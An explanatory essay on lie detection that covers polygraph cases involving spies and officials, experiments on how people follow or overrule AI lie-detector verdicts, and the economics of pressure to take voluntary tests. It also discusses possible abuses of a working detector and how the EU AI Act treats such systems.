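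The FBI investigated Tenenbaum for a year, and prosecutors declined to charge him because they had too little evidence. The Army still revoked his clearance in 2000, then restored it in 2003 and raised it from secret to top secret. The inspector general described the allegations as unsubstantiated and concluded that Tenenbaum's religion had been a factor in how officials treated him.

Officials suspected Tenenbaum before the test, and the inspector general could not establish what he said during it. But the reported confession from the test harmed him far more than the rumors had. An official questioned under a treaty could face the same danger if the other side already suspected him and controlled the only record of the interview.

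Even a less dramatic result can leave someone under suspicion for a long time. When FBI employees' polygraph results suggested deception or an attempt to beat the test, the bureau took an average of 357 days to settle the matter, according to HSToday. The verdict can also depend on who reads the charts. Wen Ho Lee, a nuclear weapons scientist suspected of spying for China, took a test in December 1998, and the contractors who gave it reported he had passed. The Department of Energy later called the result incomplete, and the FBI then decided he had failed, CBS News reported.

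### Misplaced confidence without a machine

People can be just as overconfident in their own judgment. In September 1938 Britain's prime minister, Neville Chamberlain, flew to Germany to meet Adolf Hitler, who was threatening to attack Czechoslovakia. Chamberlain wrote to his sister that Hitler, despite the hardness in his face, seemed to be "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word." At Munich later that month, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, a border region of Czechoslovakia. Hitler had said this was his last territorial demand in Europe, but his troops occupied Prague less than six months later.

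Experiments on unaided judgment suggest that Chamberlain's impression was very weak evidence of whether Hitler was honest. If he had thought before the meeting that Hitler was 50 percent likely to be lying, the impression should have lowered that estimate only to about 46 percent. It is hard to know how much the impression influenced him, because he also feared a war that Britain was not ready to fight. He continued to rearm after Munich, which limited the harm. A government can similarly limit the harm from a bad detector by continuing its inspections.

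The FBI trusted its own staff, with similar results. Its agent Robert Hanssen spied for Moscow on and off from 1979 to 2001. *A Review of the FBI's Performance* (2003), by the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General, found that in 25 years the bureau never gave him a polygraph test or asked for a detailed account of his finances. After Ames's arrest, some FBI managers proposed random polygraph tests, but the bureau's leaders refused, largely because they worried about false alarms. Meanwhile, the FBI spent years investigating an innocent CIA officer for Hanssen's crimes.

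The leaders' worry was reasonable, but rejecting a weak detector does not make an agency safer unless it uses something better. Hanssen had repeatedly searched the FBI's computer system for his own name and address to see whether he was under investigation. If the bureau had reviewed those searches, it would have had a good reason to investigate him.

### Who follows a machine's accusations?

How much people trust a lie detector seems to depend on whether they asked for its prediction. For *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (2024), von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues asked 986 people to write one true and one false statement about their weekend plans. Writers could earn £2 if somebody believed their lie. The researchers trained a language model on these statements, and it correctly classified 67 percent of those left out of its training. It identified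 81 percent of the lies but also wrongly labelled 47 percent of the true statements as lies.

Another 2,040 people each judged one statement. They knew that half the statements were lies and that an accusation could cost the writer money. They could earn 50p for a correct answer. Some had no access to the algorithm, some received its verdict automatically, and others could buy the verdict for 5p. In this last group, 31 percent bought it.

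| Judges | Accused the writer | Accused when the algorithm said "lie" | Accused when the algorithm said "truth" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No algorithm available | 19% | – | – |
| Could buy the verdict but didn't | 20% | – | – |
| Bought the verdict | 58% | 85% | 6% |
| Received the verdict automatically | 30% | 40% | 13% |

Most of the increase in accusations came from seeing the verdict, rather than from more suspicious people choosing to buy it. The researchers tested this by letting another group request the verdict and then telling them it was unavailable. Those who had asked for it accused 28 percent of writers, compared with 21 percent for those who had not, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

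More accusations were reasonable in this experiment, because half the statements were lies and people without the algorithm were much too trusting. They would be a problem where lies are rarer. If one statement in ten were a lie, only 16 percent of this algorithm's accusations would be correct, and people who followed them as readily as these buyers did would mostly accuse honest writers.

A later study found the opposite problem. Monaro and colleagues (2026), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, showed 373 people an AI system's verdicts on short statements, along with its confidence in each. The more confident the system was, the further people moved away from its verdict, especially when the verdict was that somebody was lying. Setionago (2026), in *Humans actively undermine AI lie detectors*, reports that accuracy fell from 90 percent when a system worked alone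 to 76 percent once people had reviewed its verdicts. When the system was right only 54 percent of the time, human review left accuracy at 57 percent, which was no real improvement.

Some of this pattern may come from people answering on a sliding scale. A very confident verdict sits near one end, so anyone who disagrees even slightly has to move it toward the middle. But that would not explain the fall from 90 to 76 percent, because a correct verdict becomes wrong only if somebody moves it past the middle.

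The two studies are compatible because everyone in the later one received the verdicts without asking for them. In the earlier study, people who received the verdict automatically also rejected most of its accusations. Von Schenk's team suggests that those who would not have asked for the verdict ignored it completely. Suppose 30 percent of the people who received it automatically would have bought it and accused about 60 percent of writers, while the rest accused 20 percent, as they would have without the algorithm. Together they would have accused 32 percent of writers, close to the 30 percent they actually accused.

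Both teams think people hesitate to call someone a liar because a false accusation does harm. People who ask the machine for a verdict may be more ready to blame it for a false accusation. Monaro and colleagues also found that people overestimated how well humans detect lies, which would make them too willing to overrule the machine.

A government could easily make both mistakes. A minister who orders a test may follow the result too closely, while an inspector who is given a result without asking for it may ignore it even when it is good evidence. However, the experiments tested online volunteers who had at most pennies at stake, and those in the later study had no financial reason to be accurate.

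The evidence is less clear on how people treat a verdict of "truth", the one that would lead a government to cancel inspections. In the 2024 study, 87 percent of people accepted such a verdict when they had not asked for it. In the 2026 study, a very confident verdict of "truth" made people more suspicious.

### Can a fake detector make people honest?

The best argument for letting people overestimate a lie detector is that they may lie less. The JASON scientists made this point when they compared voice stress analysis to a box covered in foil. Psychologists have used fake detectors in experiments since 1971, when Edward Jones and Harold Sigall described a procedure called the bogus pipeline. The researcher attaches electrodes to a volunteer and says the machine can read the volunteer's true attitudes. As supposed proof, the machine displays several answers the volunteer gave earlier on a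 questionnaire, which the researcher has secretly seen. The researcher then asks about something more sensitive and has the volunteer guess what the machine will show. A volunteer who believes in the machine expects it to expose any lie.

People seem to answer more honestly when they wrongly believe a machine can detect their lies. Roese and Jamieson (1993), in *20 Years of Bogus Pipeline Research*, combined 31 studies and found that people gave fewer answers meant to make themselves look good. The effect was larger when people had to guess the machine's reading. Aguinis, Pierce and Quigley, in *Conditions Under Which a Bogus Pipeline Procedure Enhances the Validity*, found that more people admitted to smoking frequently when they thought a machine could check.

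An admission of smoking is probably true, because few people would invent one. Answers about attitudes are harder to interpret, because a volunteer who expects the machine to find him prejudiced may report more prejudice than he feels. The volunteers also had far less to lose than a government hiding missiles.

The accounts of two convicted spies offer weak evidence about higher stakes, because both men were explaining their crimes after the fact. Ames said he might not have started spying if he had known he would face a polygraph the following year. Hanssen said he would never have spied if he had thought the risk of detection was very great, but he named financial disclosure, not the polygraph, as the strongest deterrent.

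A fake or weak detector helps only if the person being tested believes in it and the person reading the result knows it is unreliable. If both believe in it, the tester may cancel inspections because of a pass that means nothing. A police force can often hide its doubts from the people it tests, but two governments would struggle to do so, because each would be both testing and tested. Each would also want evidence of the detector's accuracy before relying on it, and that evidence would reveal the weakness.

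### How long would the belief last?

Experiments with fake detectors usually last a single session, so they show little about how long people keep trusting the detector. Liars who pass would have good reason to stop trusting it. Suppose an official is 90 percent sure that a detector is 99 percent accurate, and sees a 10 percent chance that it is only 74 percent accurate. If he lies and passes once, he should be only 26 percent sure that it is 99 percent accurate. After a second successful lie, he should be about 1 percent sure. An honest official would lose confidence just as quickly if he failed, but would have no reason to doubt the detector if he passed.

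Ames's experience partly fits this. He said that passing in 1986 made him more confident and less anxious. But he was still nervous before the 1991 test, because he thought even an honest person could fail a polygraph by chance.

Contracts like the painter's would also become weaker if people lost this belief. If the painter thought the detector was 99 percent accurate, a $1,100 penalty would deter him from skipping an undercoat to save $1,000. It would no longer deter him once he learned that the detector was 74 percent accurate.

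A government that got hold of the detector could check its accuracy before any official took a real test. It could have officials tell 50 lies in private and count how many passed. A detector with 99 percent accuracy should miss none or one, while one with 74 percent accuracy should miss about 13.

Ordinary people may go on believing in a detector for much longer. Suspects still confess to polygraph examiners after decades of public criticism of the test, probably because most of them have never studied it or taken it before. According to the National Academies' announcement, the polygraph may draw confessions from offenders who are unaware of its weaknesses. But a government cheating on a treaty can hire people who know those weaknesses.

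## If a detector worked, could anyone refuse it, and who would control it?

A right to refuse a reliable lie detector would protect people only partly, because others would suspect that anyone who refused had something to hide. People with good answers would volunteer to get better terms, which would put pressure on everyone else to take the test. The harm it did would depend largely on who chose the questions, since voters might use it to ask a minister about bribes, while a ruler might use it to ask army officers about their loyalty.

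### How a voluntary test becomes compulsory

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, explains this pressure with boxes of apples. A box holds up to 100 apples, and the seller knows how many are inside. He can't lie about the number, because the buyer will count the apples later, but he can keep quiet. If he does, a sensible buyer should assume the box is empty, since a seller with three apples would have said "at least three." For the same reason, "at least six" must mean exactly six. So the seller does best to give the exact number. Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same result for a salesman who can hold back facts about a product but can't misstate them. Buyers respond with "extreme skepticism" and assume anything he holds back is very bad.

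A reliable lie detector would extend this argument to things that only the seller knows. Suppose sellers have goods worth anything from 0 to 100 to a buyer, with every value equally likely, and worth nothing to the sellers. Buyers can't tell the goods apart, so they pay 50 for each. Then a free lie detector test lets sellers prove what their goods are worth. Every seller whose goods are worth more than 50 takes it. The untested goods are now worth 25 on average, so buyers pay 25 for them, and sellers whose goods are worth more than 25 take the test too. After seven rounds, only sellers whose goods are worth less than 1 remain untested.

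A fee stops this process earlier. Suppose the test costs 10 and everyone below some value *t* stays out. Buyers then pay *t*/2 for untested goods, and a seller exactly at the cutoff does equally well either way:

**t − 10 = t/2, so t = 20**

Sellers whose goods are worth less than 20 refuse the test and receive 10 each. The other 80 percent take it, although half of them would be better off if nobody had invented it. A seller with goods worth 40, for example, used to get 50 and now keeps 30 after paying the fee. He takes the test because refusing would leave him with 10. The sellers lose an average of 8, and the buyers gain nothing.

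Insurers already benefit from this kind of pressure. *Unraveling Privacy* (Peppet, 2011) describes an American insurer that offered drivers discounts of up to 25 percent for letting a device monitor their driving. As good drivers accept such offers, insurers may come to assume that everyone else drives badly. An executive at a company installing iris scanners in León, Mexico, expected everyone to join eventually and said that "opting out actually puts more of a flag on you."

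### Would everyone really give in?

*Privacy concerns, voluntary disclosure of information, and unraveling* (Benndorf, Kübler and Normann, 2015) reports on a laboratory job market in which workers could pay to reveal how productive they were. When some workers did so, others often followed, but less often than the theory predicted.

American laws on salary history provide evidence from outside the laboratory. By 2024, 21 states had some form of ban on asking job applicants about their previous pay, but applicants could still volunteer it. In a survey of workers, Agan, Cowgill and Gee (2024, *The Gender Disclosure Gap*) found that 28 percent disclosed their pay even if nobody asked, 52 percent did so only if asked, and 19 percent never did. About 63 percent said they would disclose even an unflattering salary rather than be among the last 10 percent to keep quiet. The share who volunteered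 their pay rose by 6 to 8 percentage points in a year and a half, though the researchers don't claim the bans caused the increase.

*Salary History and Employer Demand* (2023), a field experiment with hundreds of recruiters, found that employers thought worse of applicants who did not disclose their pay. But applicants who disclosed high pay got fewer callbacks, even though they received higher offers. The theory assumes that everyone knows which answers the audience wants. *Silence is Safest* (2018), on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, suggests that people may stay silent when they don't know. An applicant who doesn't know her employer's politics may do best to keep quiet about her own.

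People who refuse on principle also protect others. Return to the free test and suppose that a share *r* of sellers never take it, whatever their goods are worth. The rest take it if their goods are worth more than the average untested one. Solving for the point at which the two are equal gives:

**price of untested goods = 100 × √r / (1 + √r)**

| Share who refuse on principle | Price of untested goods |
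|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 19% | 30 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 100% | 50 |

If 19 percent of sellers refused the test on principle, the same share as the workers who never disclose their pay, an untested seller would get 30 instead of almost nothing. But a principled seller with goods worth 80 would lose 50 by refusing, so this protection depends on people who will accept a large loss to keep their privacy.

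### Suspects and governments

A criminal suspect has a better excuse for refusing a bad lie detector than a good one. Suppose 10 percent of the people police question about a crime are guilty, and all the guilty refuse the test. If 30 percent of innocent people also refuse because they fear a false alarm, someone who refuses has a 27 percent chance of being guilty. If the detector improves and only 5 percent of innocent people refuse, that chance rises to 69 percent.

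If a defendant asks, American judges must tell jurors not to hold a failure to testify against him, but juries in England and Wales may draw conclusions from silence. The Humanist's *Ahead of the Curve* asks why juries shouldn't also consider a refusal to take a highly accurate lie detector test. A suspect could then still refuse the test, but his refusal could help convict him. Even the American rule wouldn't stop the police from concentrating on people who refused.

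A government could put similar pressure on a rival. In the earlier war example, country B offers A a 0.5 share of a territory when it thinks A is 80 percent likely to be strong. Suppose B instead offers 0.51 to an A that proves its strength with a perfect lie detector and 0.2 to an A that refuses the test. A strong A takes the test for the extra 0.01, so B can conclude that an A that refuses is weak. B's average share rises from 0.50 to 0.55, and a weak A loses 0.3 even though it never takes the test.

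A refusal is weaker evidence if the government has another believable reason to refuse, such as protecting unrelated secrets. An official might also claim not to know the answer, but a detector could check whether that claim is a lie.

### Loyalty tests and private thoughts

Dissent's *The Politics of the Lie Detector* describes several American politicians' calls for lie detector tests in the 1940s and 1950s, when the polygraph was the only detector available. Senator Joseph McCarthy, who accused many officials of communist sympathies, wanted a test during the debate over Charles Bohlen's appointment as ambassador to Moscow. He had suggested the same during an inquiry into the Malmedy massacre trial. When he later quarreled with the Army over two of his associates, he proposed testing everyone involved. Richard Nixon also proposed using the lie detector while he was in the House of Representatives.

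Demanding that someone take a lie detector test can damage them before any test takes place, because a refusal looks like guilt. Agreeing to a polygraph is also dangerous, since an honest person may fail. A reliable detector would remove that danger and could clear someone of a false accusation. But it would give more power to whoever wrote the questions. An official who could truthfully deny being a spy might not be able to deny that he had ever sympathized with a communist or doubted the president.

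With a working detector, a dictator could find out which supporters are sincere by regularly asking officers and officials whether they wanted him gone. He might not need high accuracy, because he might accept more mistakes than a court should. Suppose the detector catches 95 percent of lies and wrongly flags 5 percent of true statements. If 10 out of 1,000 officers were plotting against him, testing them all would expose nine or ten of the plotters and also flag about 50 loyal men.

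Employers could ask applicants about union membership, plans to have children or the lowest wage they would accept, and applicants usually couldn't test the employer in return. In the piano sale, a seller who used a test to learn the buyer's limit took the whole gain, and an employer who learned that wage could do much the same.

People now protect private thoughts by lying about them or keeping quiet. With a working detector, lying would no longer work, and silence would protect people less because refusing a test would look suspicious. This would hurt people with nothing shameful to hide, such as an employee with an illness or a believer in a country that punishes her religion. It could also expose people who never took a test, because a tester could ask an employee whether a colleague was looking for another job.

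### Trust among cartels and coup plotters

A lie detector would help people keep any agreement, including one that harms other people. Companies that secretly agree to keep prices high are tempted to undercut each other, and they can't ask a court to enforce the deal. With a detector, they could question each other's sales managers every month. Vote buying would also become easier, because a buyer who can't see a secret ballot could pay only voters who passed a test on how they had voted.

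Forethought lists price-fixing, crime rings and coup plots among the possible abuses of technology that helps groups cooperate in confidence. If a coup plotter needs 10 officers and each has a 10 percent chance of being an informer, the chance that none of them is an informer is 35 percent. Recruiting only officers who pass a test with the 95 percent detector raises that chance to 94 percent. Criminal gangs could use the same method to keep out undercover police.

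The authorities could test people as well, so it isn't obvious which side would gain more. A dictator who controlled every detector could catch more plots, while cheap, privately owned detectors could help plotters trust each other. Forethought thinks the benefits of cooperation technology are probably large enough to justify developing some versions, but calls this an open question. It also worries that some groups would get access earlier than others, and that expensive tools would mostly help the wealthy.

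### Could citizens test their rulers?

A working detector could hold powerful people to account. The Humanist proposes testing government officials at random, with questions only about corruption. Anyone who objected could choose another career. Corruption also keeps honest businesses out of a country, so the gain from reducing it could be much larger than the bribes themselves.

Testing officials for bribery is a better use of a detector than searching for rare spies. If 100 of 1,000 officials take bribes, the 95 percent detector would flag 95 of them and 45 honest officials, so about two thirds of its flags would be correct. Investigators could then look for evidence in the flagged officials' bank accounts. But a president who controlled the tests could spare his allies and use even the false alarms to remove his rivals. Drawing names by lot and publishing the questions would make this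 harder, but the officials who had to pass the law would also face the tests.

Forethought suggests a less intrusive way to check on institutions, in which AI systems could compare an institution's internal records with its public claims and show people any contradictions without revealing the records. It cites Britain's Post Office, whose faulty computer system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions. This approach would also spare employees from questions about their own beliefs.

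Supporters of open access add that friends, small firms and community groups, not just governments, could use detectors to build trust. Wider access would reduce the advantage a sole owner would have. But people would still feel pressure to be tested, and it might be worse in a small group, where everybody would know who had refused.

### What the law allows

The European Union regulates AI lie detectors but does not ban them outright. Where EU or national law permits police to use AI systems "as polygraphs or similar tools", the AI Act classes those systems as high-risk, according to the text in Statewatch's *Annex I*. It does the same for those used in migration, asylum and border control. The European Commission gives the example of a system that analyzes a traveler's behavior while an officer interviews her at an airport, a use much like iBorderCtrl's.

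High-risk systems have to meet requirements such as accuracy, documentation and human oversight, but the rules for these uses do not apply until 2 December 2027. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that an amending law, which took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed them from 2 August 2026. One reason for the delay was that the technical standards weren't ready, according to the European Parliament research service's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

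The Act is stricter about emotion recognition, which means inferring people's feelings or intentions from biometric data such as their faces or voices. Since 2 February 2025 it has banned systems that infer emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act classes other uses as high-risk. Biometric Update's *Is the EU AI Act leaving a backdoor for emotion recognition* points out that those using such systems need not inform anyone when they are detecting, preventing or investigating crime.

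Small differences in design can change which rules apply. The European Commission says that software which transcribes police interviews and flags changes in tone is not a polygraph-like tool if it draws no conclusion about truthfulness, though it might still count as emotion recognition. A police officer could easily use those flags to judge truthfulness. An employer's detector that analyzed only written words would probably fall outside the workplace ban, but the Act treats AI that evaluates job applicants as high-risk.

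Many of these rules are meant to protect people from bad technology. A detector that worked would more easily meet a standard of accuracy, so the Act might offer less protection against it. Other laws restrict the use of tests regardless of their accuracy. French law has barred the commercial use of brain scans since 2011, and the American act of 1988 restricts lie detector tests by private employers.

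### Which safeguards would hold?

Two sides could agree on a short list of permitted questions and have a neutral operator, much like Forethought's proposed AI auditor, report only whether each answer passed. But a person with nothing to hide could still offer to answer a question not on the list, and her rivals would feel pressure to do the same.

Mutual testing would reduce the unfairness of one-sided access, at least between parties of similar strength. Two companies could test each other before a merger, but a job applicant who insisted on testing the employer might lose the job to someone who didn't. People could still notice who had refused, even with a neutral operator or mutual testing.

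A right to refuse without penalty deals with that pressure directly, but it is hard to enforce. Peppet compares laws that forbid asking for information, volunteering it or using it. The salary bans show the weakness of a rule against asking. Forbidding people to volunteer information can work in special cases. American banks, for example, are forbidden to discuss the results of official examinations publicly, because if some did, customers might abandon any bank that kept quiet. But a general ban on telling employers good things about yourself would conflict with free speech.

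Peppet thinks rules against using the information have the best chance of working. A 2008 American law forbids health insurers to use genetic information, so people with good genetic results can't use them to get cheaper cover, which would raise the price for everyone else. A similar law could forbid employers to consider either a lie detector result or a refusal to take the test. But an employer could usually find another reason to reject an applicant. Similarly, some American colleges promise to ignore applicants' financial need, yet they can favor early applicants, who are less likely to need aid.

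People who expected to pass would also oppose such a law. In the example where the test costs 10, the 40 percent of sellers whose goods are worth more than 60 gain from the test. Peppet expects many powerful and well-off people to benefit from disclosure.

A ban on testing can also do harm. In the used-car market, a test creates a gain by letting good cars sell. In the example with goods worth 0 to 100, every item sells anyway, so the test only moves money from some sellers to others and wastes the fee. It therefore makes sense to allow tests about hidden faults or treaty violations, where secrecy prevents deals, and to forbid tests of political opinions or an applicant's lowest acceptable wage. The line will not always be clear, since an employer might say that a question about loyalty was about theft.

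A right to refuse would be especially weak between governments because no court can tell one government to ignore another's refusal. Two governments might do better to give up that right for a few agreed questions and test the same kinds of officials on both sides on a fixed schedule. Neither could then gain an advantage by volunteering for those tests, though either could still embarrass the other by offering to answer more questions.
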